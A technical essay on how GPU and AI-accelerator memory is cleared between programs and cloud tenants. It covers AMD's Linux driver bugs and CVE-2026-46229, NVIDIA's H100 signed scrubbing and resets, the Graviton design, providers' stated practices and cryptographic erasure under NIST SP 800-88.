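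The driver came to clear more memory because of an unrelated concern about hardware errors. Some AMD GPUs have reliability, availability and serviceability (RAS) features. When such a GPU detects damaged data that it cannot repair, it attaches an error marker, called poison, so that a program that uses the data gets an error instead of a wrong answer. Kuehling explained in a later change that these markers could pass from one process to another, because some kinds of write replace the data but leave the marker. The copy engine's 32-byte writes remove it. On GPUs with RAS enabled, the driver therefore began to wipe all device memory when it was freed.

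Whether the driver wiped a graphics program's data could now depend on a reliability feature that the program's owner might never have heard of, as on the Tesla card that Maurice and colleagues tested.

### Keeping track of clear blocks

A driver that clears memory on free and again on allocation often does the same work twice. In late 2023, AMD's developers discussed avoiding this by marking the free blocks that were already clear in the kernel's "buddy" allocator, which manages memory as blocks that it can split and merge. The driver would clear blocks on free, mark them, and on allocation clear only the unmarked ones.

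In that discussion, Kuehling (2023, *drm/amdgpu*) was concerned that filling memory with zeros might encourage careless programmers to rely on finding zeros, and that their programs would then fail on older kernels. He also pointed out that the proposed code kept the existing wipe alongside the new one, duplicating the work it was meant to save. He could not tell whether a program freeing memory would have to wait for the wipe.

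One message in the same exchange warned that the driver would need a way to remove every "clear" mark after a computer resumes from suspend, a state in which its devices are powered down. Christian König, a maintainer of the driver at AMD, explained that device memory should in theory contain only zeros after a resume, but "in practice that's not always true". The feature went into the kernel without a step to remove the marks.

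In March, Paneer Selvam (2024) posted a near-final version in *drm/amdgpu*. It set the wipe flag on every buffer, whether or not the GPU had RAS, and filled with zeros instead of the old pattern. After a successful wipe, the driver recorded the memory as clear. When a program requested cleared memory, the driver checked each block, skipped those recorded as clear and filled the rest, at most 256 MiB at a time to avoid timeouts. A 2 GiB buffer with no clear blocks would therefore need at least eight fills, while one made entirely of clear blocks would need none.

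Five months later, Deucher (2024), in *drm/amdgpu*, made the driver clear every graphics allocation in device memory, whether or not the program asked. Deucher accepted that this would slow allocation but expected the tracking to recover some of the time. According to the same note, the change fixed "high CPU spikes" that appeared when the driver cleared memory on release. Background clearing had evidently used CPU time on the host, even though the GPU did the filling.

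The driver now had both kinds of clearing for graphics memory, but tracking which blocks were clean made one depend on the other. Clearing every block on allocation would correct any mistake in the earlier wipe. The driver instead skipped any block marked clean in its records, so a block marked clean by mistake would not be cleared on allocation.

### The clear-tracking bug

The problem first showed up in Windows games running on Linux. According to the bug report *drm_buddy clear page tracking sometimes returns non-zeroed pages*, users saw anything from wrong images to a GPU that hung at launch. The software that runs these games had requested zeroed memory but received memory in which every bit was one. The fault appeared with the clear-tracking changes and was absent from the kernel just before them. The reporter could reproduce it on one computer but not on two others.

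Vock (2025), in *Fix AMDGPU VRAM zeroing*, a developer who was investigating the report, inspected the code and concluded that the problem was much worse than a few dirty pages. Vock's account of the leak went as follows:

1. A program frees a buffer. The driver fills it with zeros and marks its blocks as clear.
2. A second program asks for zeroed memory. The driver finds the marks, skips the fill and hands over the blocks, which really do contain zeros.
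3. The second program writes its own data there, but the marks stay in place.
4. The second program frees the buffer. The driver finds the marks again and skips the wipe.
5. The blocks return to the free pool marked as clear, and the next program that asks for zeroed memory receives the second program's data.

If this was right, the driver was skipping the wipe exactly where a program had left data, and any application could receive another's memory.

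AMD's developers agreed that the marks were unreliable but disputed the fourth step. In the discussion of Vock's patch, Paneer Selvam replied that the driver used a different function on release, which filled the whole buffer without checking the marks. The March 2024 code supports this. The function that skips marked blocks runs on allocation, and the one that runs on release does not check the marks. By Paneer Selvam's account, a leak also required the wipe on release to be missing, for example because the buffer lacked the wipe flag, while the old mark survived. The driver would then skip the marked block at the next allocation and hand over dirty memory as zeroed.

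The narrower account is more convincing because Vock inferred the general leak from the code without recovering another program's data, and the games received a uniform pattern of ones. Even so, König recalled recommending internally that the driver mark memory as dirty after clearing it for a new owner, and as clean only after the wipe on release. It sounded to König as if nobody had implemented the plan that way.

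The repair took several attempts. Vock first proposed to mark every block as dirty as soon as the allocator chose it. König objected that the driver would then lose the information before using it and would clear everything, which defeated the purpose of tracking. In June 2025, Paneer Selvam (2025, *drm/amdgpu*) proposed to remove the "clear" mark wherever the wipe on release failed to run. König (2025, *drm/amdgpu*) replied that the mark should not be set at that point and asked for a warning if it ever was. In a separate change, Pelloux-Prayer (*drm/amdgpu*) fixed a function that could return a meaningless result when every block was already marked clear, and wrote that this "possibly" closed the same report.

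The fix that did close it changed what the driver does when it resumes from suspend. Paneer Selvam (2025) found that after a resume, device memory contained data from the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware, although the allocator still had that memory marked as clear. The driver now removes the mark from every free block when it resumes, so it clears those blocks again before giving them to a program that needs zeros. The developers had discussed this step in December 2023, and König pushed the change to the kernel's graphics fixes about nineteen months later, on 16 July 2025.

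König approved a near-final version of that fix but was still "not 100% sure" that it fully resolved the issue, and asked people to watch for the new warning. In October 2025, Paneer Selvam (2025, *drm/buddy*) reorganised the allocator to keep clear and dirty blocks in separate search trees, partly to make the code easier to follow.

The resume fault was less serious for a tenant than the leak Vock feared, because the leftover data came from firmware and servers seldom suspend. But it exposes a limit of the method, since a mark records a past action by the driver, and other parts of the machine can later write to the memory without notifying the driver.

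### CVE-2026-46229

The gap that the 2019 change opened for compute memory lasted almost seven years. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, describes the flaw, which the Linux kernel project published on 28 May 2026. Compute buffers had the flag for wiping on release but not the one for clearing on allocation, so a new buffer could contain "stale data from prior use" that programs running on the GPU could read. The graphics interface already cleared all its allocations.

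The leftover data described in the record includes, in particular, remnants of page tables. The driver keeps the GPU's page tables in device memory and frees them like any other allocation. A year earlier, in the discussion of the clear-tracking bug, König wrote that the driver still did not wipe kernel allocations on release, or wipe anything while suspending. Page tables are kernel allocations, so this exception probably explains how their remnants reached users. The driver did not wipe the pages when the kernel released them or clear them before a compute program received them.

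The objection to relying on clearing on free is that every component sharing the memory has to do it. Here, compute programs always cleared the memory they freed, but they shared it with a component that didn't.

As with the games, people could notice the fault because software broke. RCCL, AMD's library for communication between GPUs, relied on certain fields of a new buffer being zero. When those fields held old data, the opening exchange between two GPUs failed and the program crashed. Software that writes to its memory before reading it would have shown no symptom, and an attacker who read the old data would have had no reason to report it.

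It is hard to judge how much a tenant lost by this. Page-table entries contain addresses, which reveal how the system arranged its memory and might help an attacker prepare another attack, but they don't contain a customer's documents. The record's wording is not limited to page tables, though, and before the driver began to wipe graphics memory on release, a compute buffer could presumably have contained a graphics program's data too. Mondoo, a security company, lists a severity of 5.5 out of 10, which reflects the crashes but no loss of confidentiality. That is strange for a flaw whose title refers to "stale data exposure", and an operator who sorts updates by their effect on confidentiality could easily overlook it.

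The flaw affected kernels from version 5.4 onward. MITRE lists fixes in 6.6.140, 6.12.90, 6.18.32, 7.0.9 and 7.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46229* lists the kernels in its Enterprise Linux 8 and 9 as unaffected, so a version number alone doesn't show whether a particular server was affected. In 2025, AMD said that kernels from 6.10 onward contained the fix for its earlier leak of global memory between processes. A customer who relied on that statement would still have been running a kernel that did not clear compute memory on allocation.

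The remedy was to set both flags. The driver now clears AMD's compute memory on allocation, a step Kuehling removed in 2019, and also on release, the step that replaced it. The tracking avoids most of the duplicate work that would once have made doing both slow.

### NVIDIA's scrubber and Intel's driver

NVIDIA's open-source kernel module is the part of its Linux driver that runs with the operating system's privileges. The module contains a scrubber and connects it to the allocator for physical device memory. On a GPU divided with MIG, the scrubber works with the instance that owns the memory.

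The scrubber clears pages by sending the copy engine one command per page to fill it with zeros. It numbers each command and records the number, along with the page's address and size, in a list that holds about 4,000 entries. The engine updates a counter as it works, and the driver compares the counter with the list to find which pages are finished and return them to the allocator. If the list is full, the scrubber waits for earlier work to finish before submitting more.

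An allocation can also wait for a scrub. The driver searches the list for unfinished work that overlaps the requested pages and, if it finds any, waits until the engine's counter has passed it. This satisfies the order condition much as AMD's fences do. If the driver cannot submit a fill, the scrubber returns an error to its caller, whereas AMD's 2019 routine logged a warning and released the memory.

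NVIDIA's method also depends on records. If the driver finds no entry for a page, it continues without waiting. This check can't distinguish a page that was never submitted for scrubbing from one that the engine has finished scrubbing. The scrubber therefore covers only the pages that the calling code submits, and its source file shows how a scrub works but not which allocations or frees trigger one.

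That leaves open what a CUDA programmer may assume about the contents of newly allocated memory, and Di Pietro and colleagues could not settle the question from NVIDIA's documentation in 2013. The zeroed pages that the *GPUBreach* attacker found suggest that the driver clears memory on at least some systems. But that isn't a promise by NVIDIA that every new allocation contains zeros, so a program that depends on zeros should write them itself. This section describes the ordinary scrubber. Clearing in confidential mode raises separate questions of trust.

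Intel's Linux driver, Xe, already cleared new buffers for users. In June 2025, Brost (2025) proposed in *drm/xe* that it also clear buffers on free, so that programs would spend less time waiting for new memory. The proposal used the same marks as AMD's driver to skip blocks that were already clear. On release, it cleared only users' buffers, not the kernel's.

That exclusion does no harm as long as the driver also clears memory on allocation, because the kernel's leftover pages are not marked as cleared and the driver clears them before a user can read them. The same exclusion caused trouble in AMD's compute interface, which did not also clear memory on allocation. Another Intel developer asked Brost for test results showing that the change reduced waiting. When AMD posted its fix for suspend and resume, a reviewer at Intel alerted Brost that Xe might have the same problem.

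### How much a correct driver can guarantee

A driver without these bugs meets the order condition because fences and progress counters let it confirm that a fill has finished before it reassigns the pages, even though the GPU works asynchronously. It also meets the condition of physical effect for the memory it fills, if the hardware carries out the writes correctly.

The routines described here overwrite only device memory, the HBM on an AI accelerator. They don't reach registers, local memory or the private memory of the GPU's security processors, which need their own clearing mechanisms. They also don't run when a serving program passes memory blocks from one user to another inside its own process.

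The hardest condition to meet is that no path may skip the clearing, as AMD's own code illustrates. Paneer Selvam's proposal of June 2025 dealt with the cases in which the wipe on release didn't run. The driver might fail to lock the buffer or have no room to record another fence. The buffer might lack the wipe flag, the device might be suspending or unplugged, or the copy engine might reject the fill. Most of these cases are rare, and some are sensible exceptions, since a driver cannot wipe a device that is no longer there. But a deterministic guarantee has to hold in all of them, so the driver must either withhold the pages or be certain to clear them later. Clearing on allocation does the latter if the driver's records of which blocks are clean are correct. A more cautious driver would treat every block as dirty unless it had seen a wipe finish since the last possible write, and would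 treat all blocks as dirty after a resume, a reset or a restart.

Even a bug-free driver can't guarantee that memory is cleared if a tenant controls the driver. When a cloud provider gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the driver normally runs inside that machine, under the tenant's control. A new tenant who wants to see old data can load a modified driver that doesn't clear memory on allocation. The previous tenant's driver may not have wiped the memory either, if the provider destroyed the virtual machine abruptly. In this arrangement, the provider has to clear the memory itself between rentals, before the next tenant's driver can access the device.

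If the driver runs on the provider's host instead, tenants cannot tamper with it, but the provider or anyone else with administrator rights there can replace it, change its settings or read the memory before the wipe. A tenant can allocate memory and check that it contains zeros, which is some evidence of how the host treats earlier customers' data. She cannot run the same check on her own pages after releasing them.

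## The case for clearing by trusted hardware

A hostile host can make a driver skip a wipe and report it as done, so supporters of trusted hardware want the accelerator itself to enforce clearing. The driver can still choose pages and request wipes, but the device's circuits and firmware control whether memory can pass to another tenant, and host software cannot override them. The tenant then has to trust the manufacturer, which adds little to the trust she already places in it, since the chip computes on her plaintext.

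### Graviton's ownership table

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), developed mostly at Microsoft Research, is one of the earliest designs of this kind for GPUs. It assumes an attacker who controls the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor and has physical access to the server, but cannot open the GPU's package. Such an attacker can use the driver to map a victim's pages into another program's address space while the victim is still using them, instead of waiting for leftover data.

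Graviton stops the driver from editing page tables and gives that job to the command processor, the unit on the GPU that receives commands and passes them to the compute and copy engines. The driver still chooses which physical pages a program gets, but it has to request the mapping from the command processor.

The command processor checks each request against a table with one entry for every 4 KB page. Each 64-bit entry records who owns the page, whether it is free, how many times it is mapped and whether it is locked. The table sits in GPU memory that neither the host nor programs on the GPU can reach. It occupies 12 MB on a 6 GB card, or about 0.2% of memory. At the same rate, an 80 GB H100 would need about 160 MB.

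A protected program's pages are locked, and the command processor unmaps them only when given a message authentication code, a short checksum that only someone with the program's secret key can compute. The driver cannot forge a code without the key, and it cannot reuse an old one because each code covers the address range and depends on a counter. The command processor also rejects requests to map a page that belongs to a different protected program. One of the design's four rules is that a page must be clear before a new owner can map it.

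Graviton meets this rule in different ways depending on how the program gives up its memory. When a program frees a buffer normally, its runtime library launches a kernel that fills the pages with zeros. The library then computes the authentication code and gives it to the driver, which passes it to the command processor, and the command processor unmaps the pages. The command processor never checks that the pages contain zeros. Only the owner can authorize the release, so an owner who authorizes it without clearing the pages exposes only her own data.

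A crashed program cannot authorize anything, but the provider still needs to reclaim the memory, so the command processor also accepts an unauthorized request to shut a program down. It finds every page that only this program was using, unmaps it and clears it. It then flushes all the caches, because its writes bypass the caches that serve the compute cores. A hostile driver can misuse this request to kill a running job, but the data is erased before anyone else can map the pages.

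This handles the crashes and killed jobs that a driver's clearing routine can miss. Volos and colleagues are less specific about small stores such as registers and local memory. They say only that the GPU can flush them when it switches between programs, and they present this as an extension to the design.

The team could not test the design on real hardware because outsiders cannot reprogram the command processor of a commercial GPU. Instead, they emulated the new commands on an NVIDIA gaming card by interrupting the host, which did the work in software. With small pages, freeing memory took 0.28 milliseconds instead of 0.03, and with large pages it took 0.66 instead of 0.05. The team attributes most of the increase to the emulation. Applications ran 17% to 33% slower, mainly because data and commands were encrypted on their way to and from the GPU. These figures are a poor guide to how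 long clearing would take in a finished chip.

### Signed scrubbing on the H100

NVIDIA built confidential computing into the H100, a commercial GPU. In this mode, the host's CPU encrypts the memory of the tenant's virtual machine and isolates it from the host. The GPU driver runs inside that virtual machine, so the tenant controls it. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region" that a firewall blocks the host from accessing. However, the driver's commands to the GPU still cross a link that a hostile operator can watch and alter.

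The ordinary scrubber sends its fill commands over that link to a copy engine. In confidential mode the driver sends them instead to SEC2, the H100's security processor, which can check signatures. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure by intercepting the driver's signing functions and tracing the calls back to the code that frees memory:

1. When the driver first connects to the GPU, the two agree on a shared secret. They derive a set of keys from it, including one for signing scrub commands.
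2. When the driver frees pages, it writes a series of fill commands into a buffer. It splits a large allocation into chunks, each with its own commands.
3. The driver computes an HMAC for each chunk's commands. This is a type of message authentication code, and it works as a signature between two parties who share a key.
4. SEC2 fetches the commands and checks the HMAC. If it is valid, SEC2 fills the chunk with zeros.
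5. After each chunk, SEC2 updates a semaphore, a value in memory that the driver watches. The driver can then reuse the space that held that chunk's HMAC.
6. After the last chunk, a final semaphore forces the hardware to flush its caches and reports that the whole block is clear.

The cache flush helps meet the condition that clearing take physical effect, and the HMAC helps meet the condition that it cannot be bypassed. A hostile host cannot shorten a fill, redirect it to other pages or forge a new one, because SEC2 would reject the command.

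Gu and colleagues found that earlier versions of the driver signed scrub commands with a key also used for other SEC2 commands. Cryptographers avoid such reuse because a signature made for one purpose may be accepted for another, although the team describes no attack that exploited it. Newer drivers reserve two keys for scrubbing, one for signing and one for encryption. They do not use the encryption key yet, and the team suspects that NVIDIA intends it for a later version.

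For now, the scrub commands pass through the host's memory in readable form. The operator can't learn the contents of the pages from them, but can see when the tenant frees memory. Each fill command also specifies how much memory to fill, so the operator might be able to tell when the tenant unloads a model and roughly how large it was.

The more serious weakness is that SEC2 cannot protect its replies to the driver. It can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, and no key exists for messages in that direction. Its semaphores are therefore unencrypted values in memory that the host can overwrite. The GPU's copy engines do encrypt their completion signals, so the same chip has hardware that can protect such messages. Gu and colleagues could not explain why SEC2 lacks it and ask NVIDIA to clarify.

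### What a forged completion signal could do

A host that drops a scrub command gains little if the driver waits for confirmation before reusing the pages, but on the H100 the host can also forge the confirmation. Gu and colleagues reported the exposed signals to NVIDIA but did not describe a working attack, so the consequences in this table are inferences from how the protocol works.

| What the host does | What happens to the scrub | Who might read the old data |
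|---|---|---|
| Alters a fill command | SEC2 rejects it, and the driver keeps waiting | Nobody |
| Withholds the completion signal | The scrub finishes, but the driver keeps waiting | Nobody |
| Sends the signal too early | The driver may reuse pages that still hold data | Another program in the same virtual machine |
| Drops the command and forges the signal | The driver treats uncleared pages as clean | Another program in the same virtual machine |

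When the driver keeps waiting, the result is denial of service, which confidential computing doesn't try to prevent. If the signal comes early, SEC2 could also corrupt data by zeroing a page after its new owner has started writing to it.

A forged signal does not let the host read anything, because the firewall still closes off the protected region and the host gains no key. In the setup that Gu and colleagues describe, the provider passes the whole GPU to a single virtual machine, so an uncleared page stays with the same tenant. That hardly matters to a company that runs one model for its own staff. The risk is greater for a company that runs separate programs for its customers inside one virtual machine, though a hostile host would need an accomplice among those customers to get the data.

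The signed scrub thus separates programs within one rental. To keep a tenant's data from the next tenant, the H100 relies on a reset.

### The reset between tenants

A function-level reset returns one device to its starting state without restarting the server. It is a standard feature of PCI Express, the link between GPU and host. NVIDIA (2025) writes in its guide to running GPUs in confidential mode that this reset "resets and scrubs the GPU". In NVIDIA's design, the reset clears registers and on-chip memory as well as HBM, so it covers much more than a scrub of freed pages.

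The host issues the reset, and a hostile host could skip it. To protect against this, once a session between the GPU and a tenant's driver has ended, the GPU does not allow another to start until it has been reset. If the operator moves the GPU from one virtual machine to another, the second machine's driver has no keys and cannot get any until the GPU has erased the first tenant's data.

Switching confidential mode off doesn't avoid this, because Gu and colleagues report that the change takes effect only at the next reset. By their reading of NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible to the host again. If an operator never resets the GPU, the old data stays in HBM behind the firewall, and nobody can start a session to reach it.

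On older cards, Maurice and colleagues found that a reset did not always clear memory and that persistence mode could prevent clearing. NVIDIA still tells customers to turn that mode on when they use confidential computing. Without it, the driver would unload when the last program exited, destroying the session keys and leaving the GPU unusable until the next reset. Keeping the driver loaded delays the full wipe until the rental ends, but it cannot carry the session over to the next tenant.

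It also means the full wipe doesn't run between one tenant's own jobs. During a rental, clearing freed HBM depends on the signed scrub, and clearing registers and local memory depends on what the GPU does when it switches programs.

An operator might try to replace the firmware with a version that skips the wipe. The H100 guards against this with secure boot, which allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. Each processor checks the signature on the next one's firmware before letting it start.

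Gu and colleagues also checked what the firewall leaves open by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB register window from the host in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Some registers have to stay open so that the host can manage the device. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't rule out that an exposed register affects clearing. Nothing in the experiment suggests that any does, and the team asked NVIDIA why those registers are exposed.

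### Scrubber firmware for virtual GPUs

NVIDIA has another scrubber, a small firmware program that runs on SEC2 while the GPU starts up. This program is easy to mistake for protection between tenants. It became visible in proposed changes to Nova, a new open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA's GPUs.

When a server divides a GPU among virtual machines with vGPU, the firmware on the GPU's management processor needs a larger working area in GPU memory. If that area exceeds 256 MB, the scrubber has to clear the memory before any other firmware runs, or the management processor's firmware hangs during start-up (Wang, 2025, in *gpu*). Wang's proposal gives no other reason for clearing the memory and doesn't mention tenants' data.

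In the 2025 version, the driver ran the scrubber whenever vGPU was on and checked once whether it had finished. A revision by Wang (2026), in *gpu*, runs the scrubber only when the working area exceeds the limit and checks every 10 milliseconds for up to two seconds. If the scrubber hasn't finished by then, the driver reports an error and aborts GPU startup. This is safer than AMD's 2019 routine, which released memory it had failed to wipe.

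Still, the scrubber runs once, before any tenant arrives, so it doesn't clear memory when a virtual GPU later passes from one tenant to another. In Wang's code, it also runs only on GPUs that start up through SEC2, whereas the H100 starts up through a different security processor. Like the zeroing that Maurice and colleagues traced to error correction, the scrubber erases data for a reason unrelated to confidentiality, and NVIDIA could drop it if later firmware no longer needed it.

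### When an operator destroys a MIG partition

NVIDIA advertises up to seven "secure tenants" on a GPU that an operator divides with MIG. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, programs in different GPU instances cannot use CUDA's mechanism for sharing memory between processes. Both statements concern partitions in use, and neither commits NVIDIA to clearing a deleted partition's memory before a new partition receives it.

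The ordinary driver probably clears a MIG partition's memory, because its scrubber works with whichever partition owns the memory. But the driver's guarantee is only as trustworthy as the host that runs it. Confidential mode cannot strengthen that guarantee, because as of November 2025 NVIDIA listed MIG, along with the Multi-Process Service, among the features that mode did not support.

An operator can reset the whole GPU, but only after moving every other tenant off it. Without a written commitment from NVIDIA about deleted partitions, a cautious operator would reassign partitions only within one customer and reset the GPU before giving any part of it to another. This policy sacrifices much of the flexibility that makes partitions attractive.

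### One tenant at a time

Some designers would go further and reserve each accelerator for one tenant until the rental ends, then reset it before the next tenant uses it. Memory then passes between customers only at a predictable time, so the provider doesn't need an accurate record of which pages are clean. The reset can be slow and thorough because no job is waiting for the device. Exclusive use also removes the parallel adversary, who could otherwise watch a neighbour through shared caches.

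Amazon Web Services (AWS) follows similar reasoning for CPUs. Its paper *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how most virtual machines keep the same CPU cores, shared with no other customer, for as long as they run. Cheaper "burstable" machines take turns on a core, and the hypervisor removes the previous machine's state at each switch. Customers can also pay for a server that nobody else uses. Cheaper services change hardware between customers more often, so they depend more on clearing it every time.

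The main objection to dedicating a whole accelerator to each customer is waste. A customer who needs a tenth of an H100 has to pay for all of it or go without. Dedicated devices also don't protect people who share a serving program from one another. If a company rents a GPU for a year and uses it to answer a million users' questions, the reset at the end of the year clears only the last users' data. Every earlier handover between users happens inside the company's own software.

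The arrangement also depends on the reset working. Zhang and colleagues' FPGA boards served one customer at a time and were reset between customers, but a photograph was still recognisable after the reset.

### What cloud providers promise

Most customers never see a reset, so they depend on the provider's account of what the reset does. The large providers are specific about how they clear a server's main memory but much less specific about accelerators.

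AWS says that when a customer stops or terminates a virtual machine, the hypervisor sets its memory to zero before allocating it to a new one. This covers "the memory allocated to" the virtual machine, which most naturally means main memory. A GPU has its own memory, and AWS explains elsewhere that the virtual machine uses the GPU directly through a pass-through connection. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the hypervisor as responsible for assigning GPUs and other accelerators to virtual machines and for recovering from hardware errors, but does not mention clearing the accelerators' memory.

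AWS also says that none of its operators has any mechanism to access data that customers send to a machine-learning accelerator or GPU. That statement covers only AWS staff, and it would remain true even if the next customer could read what the last one left. AWS may well reset every GPU between customers, and its security team told Maurice and colleagues years ago that it dealt with such concerns, but these statements don't give customers a specific commitment to rely on.

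Oracle emphasizes firmware. According to its *Secure Compute*, a dedicated hardware component wipes and reinstalls a server's firmware between tenancies, whatever type of machine the customer rents, to stop one tenant from leaving malicious code for the next. Oracle also says it power-cycles each new server. This probably protects data too, since a hard reboot was the only step that prevented leaks in every configuration Maurice and colleagues tested. But it is a weaker way to erase memory than zeroing, because DRAM loses its charge gradually and some data might survive a quick restart.

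Google has published most about its own accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), when describing a service that runs its Gemini models on users' private data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the system keeps inputs and results only as long as it needs them to answer a query and discards them when the session ends, so that attackers "cannot access past data". The TPU servers run only approved software, and administrators cannot log in to them.

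Those measures greatly reduce how many people could look for leftover data. But "discarded" can mean that software deleted only its references to the data, as when a driver frees a buffer. Google doesn't say whether anything overwrites the TPU's memory. Users of this service also share models that Google runs, so the handover that matters most to them happens inside Google's serving software. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists a TPU for confidential inference, the 8tx, as coming soon.

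Customers who rent NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode have a stronger assurance of clearing, because a session can't start without a reset, whatever the provider's usual practice. This option is becoming more widely available. Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* (June 2026) that Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a service for pooling sensitive data, now supported Hopper GPUs such as the H100. Virtual machines with a newer Blackwell GPU were in preview. The announcement covers encryption and attestation but not clearing, so customers still have to rely on NVIDIA for details of what the reset erases.

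### The firmware is closed

The strongest complaint about trusted hardware is that nobody outside NVIDIA can read the code that does the clearing. NVIDIA publishes the part of its driver that signs scrub commands, but not the SEC2 firmware that carries them out or the code behind the reset. Tenants therefore have to rely on an attestation report and NVIDIA's own assurances.

Gu and colleagues describe how the report works. Each H100 has a unique secret key fused into it at the factory. At start-up the GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report has room for 64 measurements, each a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A verifier in the tenant's virtual machine checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with NVIDIA's own. It then checks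 with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads the expected hashes from NVIDIA and compares them with those in the report.

A GPU that passes attestation is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA released. Attestation is meant to defeat an operator who tampers with the device, and it does, but it cannot detect a mistake in the release itself. If the official firmware failed to clear some small buffer, its hash would still match the official value and the check would succeed.

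Outside experts have trouble establishing basic facts about the hardware. NVIDIA said in a talk that one security processor sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, but its patents describe a different one, SEC2, doing those jobs. Gu and colleagues could not determine which account is right for the H100. They argue that the answer makes no difference to security, because the tenant has to trust both processors. It matters to anyone trying to list every store that could hold a tenant's secrets, since each processor has its own memory.

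Supporters can reply that a dishonest manufacturer wouldn't need to sabotage the clearing, because its firmware could copy the data while the GPU was computing on it. Anyone who fears that should not use the chip at all. This is a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but error is the more realistic danger. AMD has had to fix an uninitialized variable in its secure processor that could expose another component's data. The mistakes in AMD's Linux driver were found because games misbehaved and other developers could read the code. A similar mistake in SEC2's firmware might produce no symptoms, and outside developers couldn't read the code to find it.

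The history of the scrubbing key suggests that partial openness helps. Because the driver is public, Gu and colleagues could see that it had used one key for different purposes and that later versions did not. They learned much less about the part of the system inside the GPU.

A manufacturer can also let outsiders examine code without publishing it. Google hired the security firm NCC Group (2025) to review Private AI Compute, and the firm's report lists limits on what it covered, including in attestation and in encryption between the front-end servers and the component that serves the models. When Google launched the service, it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release. An audit gives more assurance than a promise, but a customer needs to check what the audit excluded.

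Formal verification would give stronger assurance, because it proves mathematically that code meets its specification in every case, including those no test covers. AWS has applied it to the part of its hypervisor that controls access to virtual machines' memory, CPU registers and devices. Scrubbing firmware looks like a good candidate too, because it is small and its task is easy to specify. A proof could show that the code writes zeros to every address on a list before it releases any of them. Engineers would still have to make sure that the list includes every place on the chip that holds data, and customers would still need a reason to believe that their GPU runs the proven code. Attestation could give them that reason, unless they want a proof of erasure that doesn't depend on the manufacturer.

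## The case for destroying a key instead of overwriting data

The driver, the H100's security processor and the reset between tenants all erase data by clearing the cells that hold it, so a larger memory means more work. Cryptographic erasure would avoid most of that work. If the accelerator encrypts each tenant's data under that tenant's own key before storing it in HBM, deleting the key makes all of it unreadable at once. With a 256-bit key for AES, the standard cipher for this purpose, the device would have to erase 32 bytes instead of 80 GB.

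Destroying a key is fast, and it does not require the driver to know which pages held a tenant's data. Zeroing depends on an accurate list of those pages, and the bugs in AMD's Linux driver show how hard such a list is to maintain. Deleting the key covers buffers that the driver moved, values that spilled out of registers and pages that a crashed program never freed, as long as the hardware encrypted them all under that key. It would also have helped on the FPGA boards where Zhang and colleagues recovered a recognisable photograph after a reset, because the attacker would have read only noise from the charge left in the cells.

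In confidential computing on CPUs, as Gu and colleagues describe it, each virtual machine has its own short-lived key, and an AES engine in the memory controller encrypts data written to memory and decrypts data read from it. The case for destroying a key on an accelerator depends on whether the hardware does the same for HBM.

### The conditions in NIST SP 800-88

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers cryptographic erasure in Special Publication 800-88, its guidance on wiping storage media. The current revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. NIST's glossary entry *CE*, which draws on this revision, defines cryptographic erase as a "purge" technique that sanitizes the keys protecting encrypted data, "making recovery of the decrypted target data infeasible".

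In their public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish two grades of erasure: "clear", which protects only against simple recovery through the device's ordinary interface, and "purge", which also defeats the best laboratory techniques. NIST ranks a properly deleted key above an ordinary overwrite because deleting the key counts as purging, while the overwrite only counts as clearing. The higher grade matters little between cloud tenants, because the next tenant has no laboratory access to the chip.

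The draft recommends considering cryptographic erasure when these conditions hold:

- The device encrypts all the data in question before storing it.
- The owner knows where on the device the key is and can sanitize that location.
- The owner sanitizes every copy of the key.
- If other keys encrypt ("wrap") the data key, the owner can sanitize those too.
- The user can identify and run the device's command for the operation.

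Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on key destruction if the device may have stored sensitive data before encryption began and that data was never sanitized. A GPU that switched from ordinary to encrypted operation would therefore need a conventional wipe first. They also warn about keys in backups or escrow, because anyone who obtains such a key can decrypt whatever ciphertext remains.

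Once the key is gone, an attacker has to guess it or break the cipher. According to BitRaser's summary of the final guidance, the cipher must offer at least 128 bits of security, and wiping a whole device is preferable to wiping part of it because a partial wipe is harder to verify. Erasing one tenant's share of a GPU would be a partial wipe.

Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote mainly with disks and similar storage in mind. In their draft, they count RAM as a storage medium but tell organizations to concentrate on media that keep data without power. The conditions still apply to HBM, and the first is the hardest to meet.

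### How a new key or counter makes old data unreadable

Many memory-encryption designs use counter mode. The hardware takes the memory address and a counter and encrypts them with AES under a secret key K. The result is a string of random-looking bits called a one-time pad. The hardware then combines the pad with the data by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

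C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, counter)

Here P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext written to memory, and ⊕ means XOR. Applying the same pad again restores the data, so decryption is P = C ⊕ AES_K(address, counter).

Suppose the data is 1010 and the pad is 0110. The memory stores 1100, and XORing that with 0110 gives 1010 again. If the key or the counter has changed, the hardware computes a different pad, say 0011, and decrypts the stored bits to 1111. In general, the reader gets P ⊕ old pad ⊕ new pad. The two pads cancel only if they are identical, and a reader who doesn't know them learns nothing about P.

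Deleting the key K makes the data at every address that the hardware encrypted under it permanently unreadable, because nobody can compute the old pads without K. Changing a counter affects only the block of memory it covers, so the hardware can use it to clear a single page. But K still exists, and anyone who obtains both K and the old counter value can recover the data. By NIST's definition, only deleting the key counts as cryptographic erasure.

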